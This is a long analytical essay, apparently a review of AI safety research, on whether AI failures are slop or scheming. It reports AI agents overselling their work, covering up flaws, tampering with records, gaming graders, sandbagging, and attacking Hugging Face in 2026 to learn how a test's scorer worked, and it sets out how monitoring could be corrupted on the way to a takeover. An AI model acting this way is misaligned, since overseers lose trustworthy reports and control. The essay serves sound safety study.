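In an invented example, a coding agent finds a flaw in its own work. It can admit the flaw, say nothing, or say nothing and remove the traces that point to it. An accepted job earns 1 point, but the agent loses 2 points if anyone finds an unreported flaw before the grade becomes final. Admitting the flaw earns 0.3 points. Removing the traces cuts the chance of discovery by 60 per cent, but the agent loses 0.2 points for the time it takes. The chance of discovery is 10 per cent if the grade becomes final on submission,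 and 50 per cent if it becomes final a month later.

| When the grade becomes final | Say nothing | Say nothing and remove the traces | Admit the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At hand-in | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| A month later | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

As the developer intended, the later grade removes the advantage of keeping quiet, but the agent now scores highest by covering up the flaw. The later grade would have produced honesty if an admission had earned more than 0.4 points, or if removing the traces had worked less well. So later rewards favour concealment only where hiding a fault earns more than admitting it, and developers have some control over that. OpenAI's confession training, for example, rewards the admission separately.

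Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which Redwood Research cites alongside Cotra's argument, describes the same process across a whole economy. People train AIs to produce results that look good by measures people can understand. When an AI cheats, they add auditors and sensors and penalize fraud discovered later. These fixes work for a long time, but eventually AIs build and run most of the monitoring, and people can no longer tell whether a clean record means nothing is wrong. The monitoring becomes corrupt, and the AIs take over.

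A model that tampers with records for months to protect its rating counts as scheming here, even if its only goal is to look successful. It might still report other AIs' misconduct if rewarded for doing so. According to the appendix, there could be plenty of warnings, but people might see the danger clearly and still be unable to fix it.

The appendix also mentions two shorter routes to the same outcome. A model's motives might grow more ambitious while it is in use, without further training. Or a model that wants high ratings might help a misaligned AI or a person displace the developers, hoping that whoever takes over will reward it.

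### Discarding the models that get caught

The second route depends on how companies choose between models. In the main part of the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests that training reinforces many kinds of gaming, which carry over into everyday use. But companies look for training methods that produce better-behaved models in everyday use. Together, these pressures favour a model that games its training and behaves well everywhere else.

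A schemer fits this description. It has a reason to game its training, because training might otherwise replace its goal. It also has a reason to behave well for users, who might otherwise complain and get it withdrawn.

Suppose a company could produce 100 different models. Thirty are honest, 60 game their training and also cheat in use, and 10 game their training but behave well in use. The company first keeps the models that score well, which are 20 per cent of the honest ones and 80 per cent of those that game their training. It then tests the remaining models on real work and keeps 90 per cent of those that behave well and 5 per cent of those that cheat.

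| | Honest | Cheats in training and in use | Cheats only in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| After selection on scores | 6 | 48 | 8 |
| After selection on behaviour in use | 5.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 |

Models that cheat only in training have gone from 10 per cent of the candidates to 48 per cent of those left. The company would see a large improvement, since only 16 per cent of the remaining models cheat in use. The final check worked as intended, but the damage came from the scores, which eliminated most of the honest models before anyone tried them on real work. If better grading let 60 per cent of the honest models through the first stage, they would make up 63 per cent of the survivors, and models that cheat only in training would make up 28 per cent.

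This argument doesn't show how many of the models that cheat only in training would be schemers. Greenblatt says schemers are only one type of such model. A model might simply have learned to use tricks only in tasks that look like training, much as a student who guesses on multiple-choice tests doesn't guess on a tax form. The selection is also much weaker than training, as is selection by any check that developers keep out of training.

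The agents that Greenblatt used are not yet of this type, since he saw them misbehave in ordinary use. But if the next models stop overselling their work, it will be hard to tell whether their developers removed the habit or selected models that confine it to training. Checking how the models behave on exploitable training tasks would help, because a model that had lost the habit should have stopped cheating there too.

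### Cheating that spreads

The third route is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. This doesn't require longer plans or repeated selection. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) links it to cheating on training tasks. One possible explanation is that a model trained to cheat against its instructions learns something more general, such as that it is a system that breaks rules.

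If so, developers could try to change what the model learns through inoculation prompting, which means telling it during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this exercise. The model may still learn to cheat, but because the cheating is permitted, it would have less reason to conclude that it breaks rules in general. Greenblatt thinks the technique might also greatly reduce the risk that selection favours schemers, although in his experience it hasn't stopped current models from overselling their work.

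Inoculation prompting is harder to use when the training data come from real work. The model has already done the customer's job without being told that cheating was acceptable, so the developer has to add that permission to the record afterwards and then train on it. Redwood Research warns that a capable model might notice that the actions don't match what it would have done with that permission. It might then learn from them in a way that barely affects its normal behaviour.

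The form of the permission may also matter. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to hack (cited in Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*).

Khursheed and colleagues tested another possible protection, giving the model a good character first. They used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, and wrote it a constitution, a document setting out how it should behave. Three of its five rules required the model to avoid harm, to be honest and never to game an evaluation. The other two required it to favour America and to prefer certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether the model had absorbed the document. After training on the constitution, the models almost always chose the cheese it favoured.

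The researchers then rewarded these models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests, but only when the request was rewritten as a mathematics problem. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests, up from 8 per cent. The models with character training did so for 60 per cent, but by 120 steps their rate was almost as high as the original model's. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate still reached 65 per cent.

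Character training had a larger effect on the models' written reasoning. When these models gave harmful answers, they first argued that their rules didn't apply 92 per cent of the time. One decided that a shiv, a makeshift knife, was acceptable because it was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way only 34 per cent of the time, and often gave no justification at all. So a model with good principles may keep them but learn to make excuses for breaking them, which resembles what Greenblatt saw when his agents explained why they could stop early.

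The second experiment is closer to how models learn to cheat in practice. The researchers trained the models on programming tasks with exploitable tests, then gave them new tasks that nobody could pass honestly because the tests contradicted the instructions. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with character training also learned to cheat, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded them for following the constitution in conversation. However, on written tasks unlike the programming ones, they cheated about half as often as the original model.

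The cheating hardly generalised to worse misconduct. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero in both experiments. In a test where the models act as agents inside an imaginary organisation, they took harmful actions slightly more often after learning to cheat. One model also lied more often on an honesty test, but its lying also rose after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable, so learning to cheat may not have been the cause.

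This counts against the idea that any model that learns to cheat will become generally malicious. It's weaker evidence about larger models, since Khursheed and colleagues tested one small model and trained it by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The training was also artificial, because every programming task could be exploited. Character training also had a drawback that an evaluator could easily overlook. On one of the two sets of programming tasks, all three AI monitors caught a smaller share of cheating by the character-trained models than by the original model. The character-trained models seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

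### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were trying to achieve. About 700 agents took part, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

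The agents already had a way to work out the answers. But from their reading of a research paper, they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. For many of them, the intended method couldn't work, because the test included impossible tasks by mistake. They attacked another company to learn how to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they had.

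METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in its data were clearly interested in altering the record of their own work. Whenever the investigators saw an agent reason about this, the agent aimed to trick the automated scorer, not the people running the test. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway.

This is stronger evidence of a goal than the unfinished work and flattering reports that Greenblatt described. The agents pursued a passing score over several days, found new methods when the usual ones failed, and set aside other considerations they had recognised. Their behaviour also fits Cotra's argument that a capable model will try to influence how people score it if it can't earn the score honestly.

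But some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a model that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. They may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher also noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. METR's inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't conclude from the incident that rewarding apparent success was the cause. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The investigators also had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

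In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives her personal view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier. The next step, in her view, would be a group of agents that keeps itself running inside an AI company without permission, which she thinks agents will probably be able to do within about six months. The group could then bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring as the company handed over more of its work to AIs.

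Her percentage is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. A reader of her post suggested a simpler interpretation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. That may well be right, but it is not very reassuring, because Alex in Cotra's 2022 scenario also begins by trying hard to score well.

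### Why scheming may not follow

None of this shows that a model in ordinary use has become a schemer. In his reply to Greenblatt, Marks of Anthropic said he had seen no sign of strategic power-seeking. Users often report overselling, so if this leads easily to scheming, one might expect clear cases of scheming by now.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely people would be to notice. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes several imaginary futures, including "Easyland", where AIs are not scheming and their other faults are manageable, and "Lurkville", where schemers are waiting for their chance. If the schemers avoid getting caught, the two futures look the same. He thinks people could be confident of living in Easyland if they had good reason to believe that AIs couldn't scheme without getting caught.

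An agent that skips half its checklist and forgets to run its tests would probably be bad at scheming, because a long deception requires consistency. Greenblatt accepts that AIs may be too disorganised to scheme unnoticed. At the beginning of 2025, he expected blatant cheating to be the main problem by the time AIs could do all AI research. He now thinks capable AIs are more likely to produce poor work that looks good.

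But Greenblatt expects this protection to be temporary. Current models do much of their reasoning in readable text and have no large shared memory that only AIs understand, which makes it harder to plan a deception without leaving evidence. He thinks developers will likely introduce unreadable reasoning, unreadable memory or both before AIs can do all AI research, and he would then worry much more about scheming. He would worry about scheming in much more capable AIs even without these changes.

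The Hugging Face attack supports only part of the argument from sloppiness. The agents cooperated well enough to run large projects over several days, although they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. They were much worse at concealment, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read and seldom trying to hide their reasoning. Cotra argues that they weren't trying to fool people and could easily have done so if they had tried. It's doubtful that this would have been easy, because the agents worked hard to fool the scorer they imagined and, as far as METR could tell, hadn't found a general way to do it by the end of the period METR studied. They did fake some entries in about 7 per cent of the records. These fakes looked like small tests, but METR can't rule out that it missed better ones.

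## Whether "error or scheming" is the right way to divide failures

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. That wasn't a simple mistake, but as far as METR could tell, they weren't after lasting power either. The agent that told Greenblatt his new computers were ready had seen the errors and left them out, but nobody has suggested that it had a plan. People who agree that such cases are a problem disagree about what kind. Some call it slop, some misalignment, some a product defect, and some an early form of scheming. Which one they choose affects what they think would fix the problem and whether they expect companies to fix it without outside pressure.

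### Slop

Wentworth, who argued that slop is a bigger danger than scheming, thinks slop can come from training as well as from a lack of ability. In a comment on his own post, he says that people who evaluate hard-to-check work have predictable biases, and work that plays to those biases will sometimes score higher than good work. He therefore expects reinforcement learning to select for slop on such tasks, even while the same AIs make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields.

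If Wentworth is right, the remedy is to get better at telling good work from bad. An evaluator who can do that doesn't need to know anything about the AI's motives. He thinks this depends on understanding the field, and gives electrical engineering as an example. Once people understand a field that well, even middling researchers can work in it without fooling themselves, and regulators can rely on its models.

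In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), AI safety researcher Abram Demski finds Wentworth's account plausible but looks for a remedy in the AI itself. He had often asked models for help with technical problems, and they gave him proofs that looked plausible but assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took even longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1.

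Those models are long out of date, but Demski's observation about their errors is still useful. When the models couldn't find a proof, they reached the conclusion through a clever but invalid argument. He would have expected a series of mostly valid steps that failed to reach the conclusion. Demski isn't sure why this happened. Approval training could explain it, because a reader can check much faster whether a proof reaches its conclusion than whether every step is valid. Imitation could also explain it, since published proofs nearly always reach their conclusions.

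Demski wants AIs to be more coherent. A coherent AI would apply what it knows in every context, follow its reasons instead of justifying an answer it had already chosen, and recognise the limits of its knowledge. He suggests borrowing ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts, though he calls all of this conjectural. He accepts that slop can be called an "alignment failure", but doesn't think that is the most precise description.

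A reader objected that an AI that produces slop almost by definition doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for making itself more powerful should fail too. The reader also thought it made little difference whether an AI failed to solve alignment by giving a convincing wrong answer or by saying "I don't know", because people would build superintelligence anyway.

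Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change improves an AI in the short term, and discard the changes that don't. Long-term effects are much harder to check, so an AI could be good at problems that depend on short-term effects and still produce slop on those that depend on long-term ones. He conceded that his position partly depends on developers listening when an AI says "I don't know".

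That answers the objection about power, but the label still covers failures with different causes. Better verification would catch both bad guesses and reports that training has shaped around what their readers fail to notice. However, only the shaped reports should become more common when developers train on a weak evaluator's approval.

### Misalignment without a scheme

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt calls the behaviour misalignment because the AIs don't seem to be really trying to do what they should. He says he would consider a human colleague who acted this way "pathologically dishonest", though he notes that traits that go together in people need not go together in AIs. He also has the impression that AIs are improving faster at making work look good than at making it good. If so, waiting for more capable models may not solve the problem.

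He also thinks the behaviour harms safety research more than it harms research that makes AIs more powerful, because safety research is harder to check. He expects developers eventually to hand nearly all safety work over to AIs, including making sure the next generation of AIs is trustworthy. He expects the misalignment to be worst in that task because it is very hard to check.

One commenter thought the comparison with a dishonest colleague confused repeated behaviour by one person with the same behaviour across many people. A person who keeps misleading you is dishonest, the commenter argued, but nobody would call young people pathological if a hundred junior programmers each made the same mistake once and learned from it. The models don't learn in the same way, which weakens this defence. Greenblatt had to correct the same model several times on a single job, and a model normally starts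 its next job with the same habits.

Marks raised a more serious objection in the discussion of the Redwood Research post. He put "misaligned" in quotation marks because many traditional notions of misalignment wouldn't cover an AI that makes only a superficial effort on tasks that are hard to evaluate. Greenblatt mostly agrees with him about the facts, so they disagree mainly about whether to reserve a frightening word for AIs that are working against people.

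### A defect in ability or in the product

Another commenter thought many of Greenblatt's concerns "straddle the boundary" between alignment and capabilities. Unfinished work and misleading reports make an AI less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to fix them, and it isn't clear what safety researchers should add. The commenter suggested asking instead how much of the AIs' unwanted work people can detect, and how much of what they detect they can correct in the next generation. On this view, overselling is mainly a problem of detection, and the important question is whether detection gets better or worse as AIs do more AI development.

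Greenblatt also expects companies to improve the versions of the problem that are easy to notice and measure. But a company could solve the problem for its own purposes by collecting good training data on the checkable parts of AI development, or by steering its research towards metrics that AIs can improve. Neither would help much with research that nobody knows how to grade. Fernandez adds that customers can't complain about faults they can't see, though he thinks they might notice that apps they had built with a better model were more pleasant to use, even if they couldn't say why.

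Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, makes the best case for treating inability as a separate danger. In the same discussion, he distinguished an AI that tries harder to appear successful than to do the task well from one that does try hard at the task but makes innocent mistakes. He thinks the innocent mistakes could be the more serious safety problem, because people can already see the lack of effort on fairly easy tasks. If companies fixed the lack of effort, their AIs might seem well aligned but still "only generate solutions that look good to humans and themselves".

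Suppose an honest AI considers 1,000 possible solutions to a problem, and only one of them works. Its own checks accept the working solution and reject 98 per cent of the others, which leaves 21 solutions, 20 of them wrong. If human reviewers then use checks with different weaknesses and catch 18 of the 20, the working solution and two wrong ones remain. If the reviewers' checks have the same weaknesses as the AI's, all 20 wrong ones remain.

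This AI evaluates its own work and keeps what looks right to it, so the errors that remain are ones that look right to it. This happens even though the AI isn't trying to fool anyone and nobody has rewarded it for impressing people. A better check would help with these errors in a way that better motives wouldn't.

### An early form of scheming

Another commenter thought Greenblatt was too generous in attributing the behaviour to "subconscious" drives, arguing that everything he described would also fit AIs trying as hard as they could to do what training rewards. They might be aiming at the reward itself, which current models can't obtain after deployment, or at something like convincing work. Either way, an AI that oversells a report might differ from one that seizes control of its own scores only in its capabilities.

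An AI's sloppy work for someone else doesn't rule out scheming, because it is weak evidence about how the AI would pursue an aim of its own. One reader objected that no conspiracy in history had succeeded with participants this careless. Another answered with the example of slave revolts. A slaver who saw enslaved people do as little as possible might have concluded that they were careless by nature, but they worked quite differently when they were fighting for themselves. Greenblatt replied to the first reader that the answer depends on whether an AI is sloppy because it can't do better or because it is trying to do something else. He thinks today's models are somewhere in between.

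Habits would produce the same reports, which weakens the argument. Marks objects to stretching the definitions of the more strategic kinds of misalignment to include simple rules of thumb. He doesn't see current AIs working out how training scores them and acting on it in very unfamiliar settings, or trying to influence the world beyond the task in front of them. Greenblatt is less sure about the first, because he thinks some OpenAI models have reasoned fairly hard and fairly consistently about their graders, though not always competently. This exchange took place in April 2026. The Hugging Face attack, which happened later, strengthens Greenblatt's side.

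The difference still matters in practice, even if one kind of behaviour can gradually turn into the other. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak says developers haven't seen significant scheming or collusion, so they can use models to monitor other models. He calls this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. He writes that if models became schemers, even measuring how aligned they were would be hard, because they already understand a lot about their own situation.

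### Five imagined futures

Greenblatt's Easyland and Lurkville belong to a set of five simplified futures that he uses to sort the possibilities.

| Future | What the AIs do | What people can see |
|---|---|---|
| Slopolis | Produce poor work that looks good on hard-to-check tasks | They could notice the problem but might struggle to solve it |
| Hackistan | Cheat blatantly, and with increasing skill | They can often detect the cheating afterwards but can't get rid of it |
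| Schemeria | Often scheme, or pursue other fairly lasting goals of their own | They have clear evidence, perhaps because they have caught AIs in the act |
| Lurkville | Scheme, but wait for an opportunity | Nothing unusual |
| Easyland | Don't scheme, and have no other serious faults | Nothing unusual |

These futures can overlap, and Greenblatt expects a blend of them. Output that is optimized for approval but wrong fits best in Slopolis. Greenblatt deliberately leaves open whether the problem there is mostly one of capabilities or mostly one of alignment, and the AIs might not know their work is bad. Slopolis could include both Wei Dai's honest AI and one that habitually oversells its work.

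Hackistan also contains approval-optimized output, since cheating on a test is a way to get a program approved. The main difference is how long the deception survives scrutiny. Even a little scrutiny exposes the blatant cheating that Greenblatt sees today, but he thinks training could eventually produce cheating that fools people for longer and under closer inspection. The AIs in Hackistan would probably report one another, but only in the kinds of cases where training had rewarded reporting. They might ignore cheating that no human would understand, and raise false alarms that people would find hard to dismiss.

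Schemeria and Lurkville differ in how the schemers expect to relate to later AIs. A schemer can wait for its successors if it expects them to share its goals, but it may try something desperate if it expects to be replaced by an AI with different goals.

The five futures don't fit on a single scale from error to scheming. The AIs in Schemeria and Lurkville could have equally dangerous goals, but people would catch only the ones in Schemeria. The AIs in Slopolis have no such goals, yet their work could be harder to see through than Schemeria's clumsy plots.

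### Evaluation as a separate problem

Carlsmith explicitly separates the two problems in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He considers how to get AIs to do alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts. He is most interested in cases where the AIs are capable of this but people fail to get them to do it.

Carlsmith begins with AIs that aren't scheming, because people would still have to tell good research from bad. They can judge the research directly, perhaps with help from other AIs. They can also judge the process that produced it, by studying how an AI behaves on tasks they can check and working out whether it will behave the same way on tasks they can't. Both approaches have limits. For example, he finds it hard to imagine that AI assistance would let average online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

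Some types of research are harder to evaluate than others. The easiest is research whose goal is to raise a number. Ordinary science is harder, but people can run experiments or check the mathematics. Conceptual research is the hardest because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record much weaker in this area. He would have AIs start with the experimental parts of alignment research and use the results to get better at evaluating the rest.

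He adds scheming only after that, and it changes several things. Excellent work by AIs in other sciences would normally be reassuring, but a schemer might do good biology and deliberately bad safety research. Evaluators would need higher standards to guard against sabotage. The AI might also try to escape or manipulate people. And it might withhold good research it could do, which researchers call sandbagging.

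Sandbagging shows most clearly that difficulty evaluating research isn't just a milder form of scheming. A perfect evaluator would reject all the bad research, but a schemer could still withhold good research. Proving that an AI wasn't scheming also wouldn't establish whether its theory was right. Carlsmith takes some comfort from evaluation problems affecting other fields too, since this gives companies reasons to work on them. He thinks this comfort is limited, partly because the stakes are lower in those fields and partly because some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate.

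### Two questions instead of one line

Carlsmith's distinction sorts the problems that people face. One can group the failures themselves by how strongly the output was selected to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, and by how coherent and lasting the goal behind the output is.

Researchers can answer the first question roughly with a number if they can compare outputs from before and after training. The number is the factor by which training multiplies the odds that an evaluator accepts a wrong answer. If an evaluator accepts 40 per cent of wrong answers, those odds are 40 to 60. In the study by Wen and colleagues, RLHF multiplied the odds by about 2.7 in both reading experiments and by about 2.2 in the programming experiment. A factor of 1 would mean that wrong answers had become no more convincing. Because the set-up is disputed, the reading figures are an unreliable guide to other models,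 but the same calculation would work for any model and evaluator.

Selection for output that looks good can also happen outside training. A person can choose the most impressive of several drafts, and a model can plan its own work around what a reviewer will miss. The AI may have no goal at all, a goal that lasts for one job, or a goal that it pursues for months and in unfamiliar situations.

| Case | Selection against the evaluator's weaknesses | Goal behind it |
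|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Little or none | None |
| Hallucinated citation | Anywhere from little to strong | Probably none |
| Flattering review | Usually strong | Usually a habit, at most an aim for the conversation |
| Concealed test failure | Usually strong | From a habit to an aim that outlasts the job |
| Deliberate sabotage | From little to very strong | Coherent and lasting |

**A random slip**, such as a misplaced decimal point, scores near the bottom on both questions. Its score on the first may be above zero, because training removes the slips that evaluators catch, and the remaining ones tend to be harder to see.

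A hallucinated citation is harder to classify. A text predictor can invent a plausible reference without any approval training, because references follow a familiar pattern. Demski points out that such a model has no natural way to separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what to write next. But one reader in the Redwood Research discussion thought recent results on the AA-Omniscience test showed that reinforcement learning reduced models' willingness to admit ignorance faster than it reduced their error rate. If so, training on approval may be causing models to keep inventing sources. A developer could test this by counting how often a model invents sources before and after this training, and how often evaluators accept them.

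Demski prefers to call these inventions "confabulations", partly because AIs, like people who confabulate, tend to defend the story when someone challenges it. Defending an invented source doesn't require a goal either, since a defence may just be the most likely continuation of a confident claim.

A flattering review of a user's business plan is a clearer case of selection, because the person who rates the review is often the person it flatters. The model may tailor the praise closely to that user and still have no aim beyond the conversation. Flattery can also be accurate, and then the output is optimized for approval but is not a failure.

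An agent can conceal a failed test in quite different ways, and the report the user reads could be the same each time. An agent that leaves the failure out of its report, then mentions it as soon as the user asks, could be acting on habit. If it also deletes the log, it looks more as if it is pursuing a goal. If it comes back a week later to change the backup copy, it is still pursuing that goal after the job has ended.

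**Deliberate sabotage** always serves a goal, but the flaw may be poorly hidden. A panicking schemer in Schemeria might disable its monitoring in full view of its developers, while a patient one might sabotage the one line of code that nobody will review. Because the model itself chooses the flaw, it can tailor it to an evaluator that played no part in its training.

The flattering review can be very hard to detect and still involve no bad intentions. A single line from error to scheming would hide this, because the review would fall somewhere in the middle, as if it were moderately hard to detect and showed moderately bad intentions. Asking two questions avoids the problem. How hard a flaw is to spot depends mostly on the first question, while whether the AI will prepare for a new check or do damage outside its task depends mostly on the second.

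The two kinds of failure also have different remedies, so a developer who has addressed one can't assume much progress on the other. Better grading can make convincing errors less common without changing a schemer's goals. Good security can stop a schemer, but the research may still be wrong.

The two questions also help clarify disagreements about priorities. In his reply to Marks, Greenblatt guessed that perhaps a third of the risk comes from AIs that scheme before they make human researchers obsolete, and two thirds from later stages. He still suggests that the early schemers should get perhaps one and a half times as much of the safety community's effort as the work of handing research over to AIs safely, because useful extra work on the handover is significantly harder to do. He has no strong view on whether scheming as a whole currently gets too much effort. Marks thinks it does, compared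 with research on evaluating AI work. Both treat the problems as distinct and set priorities by where extra research would achieve more.

### When the goal is out of sight

The second question is much harder than the first, because nobody can observe a goal directly. It also combines whether a goal is coherent with whether it lasts, and a model may have a goal that is only one of these. A model that seeks reward only in its current job could have a coherent goal that lasts an hour. Another might show a faint but lasting preference for AIs like itself and never act on it consistently.

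Even the usual signs of a goal are not conclusive, because a habit can carry over to new situations and a schemer can avoid showing those signs. Many failures can therefore only be placed within a range. The agent that left out the failed test might have no goal, a well-hidden one, or something in between, though the claim that it has a hidden goal needs more evidence. Marks is very sceptical that current AIs have hidden goals, and says that anyone who believes they do should be trying hard to produce compelling evidence.

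The first question is hard to answer because outsiders rarely have access to the model as it was before training. On the hardest tasks, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so nobody can calculate how often an evaluator accepts wrong ones. A single output also can't be classified with any confidence, because one error could get past an evaluator by chance.

Barak and Greenblatt draw different conclusions from this uncertainty. Barak thinks there isn't much scheming to mitigate at present, so research on it should concentrate on measurement and monitoring that would show if models start to scheme. Greenblatt doesn't expect the evidence to be that dependable. If the AIs that fully automate AI research are schemers, he thinks there is only about a 50 per cent chance of evidence he would find conclusive. He therefore wants people to work on countermeasures now, before anyone can say what goals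 the AIs have.
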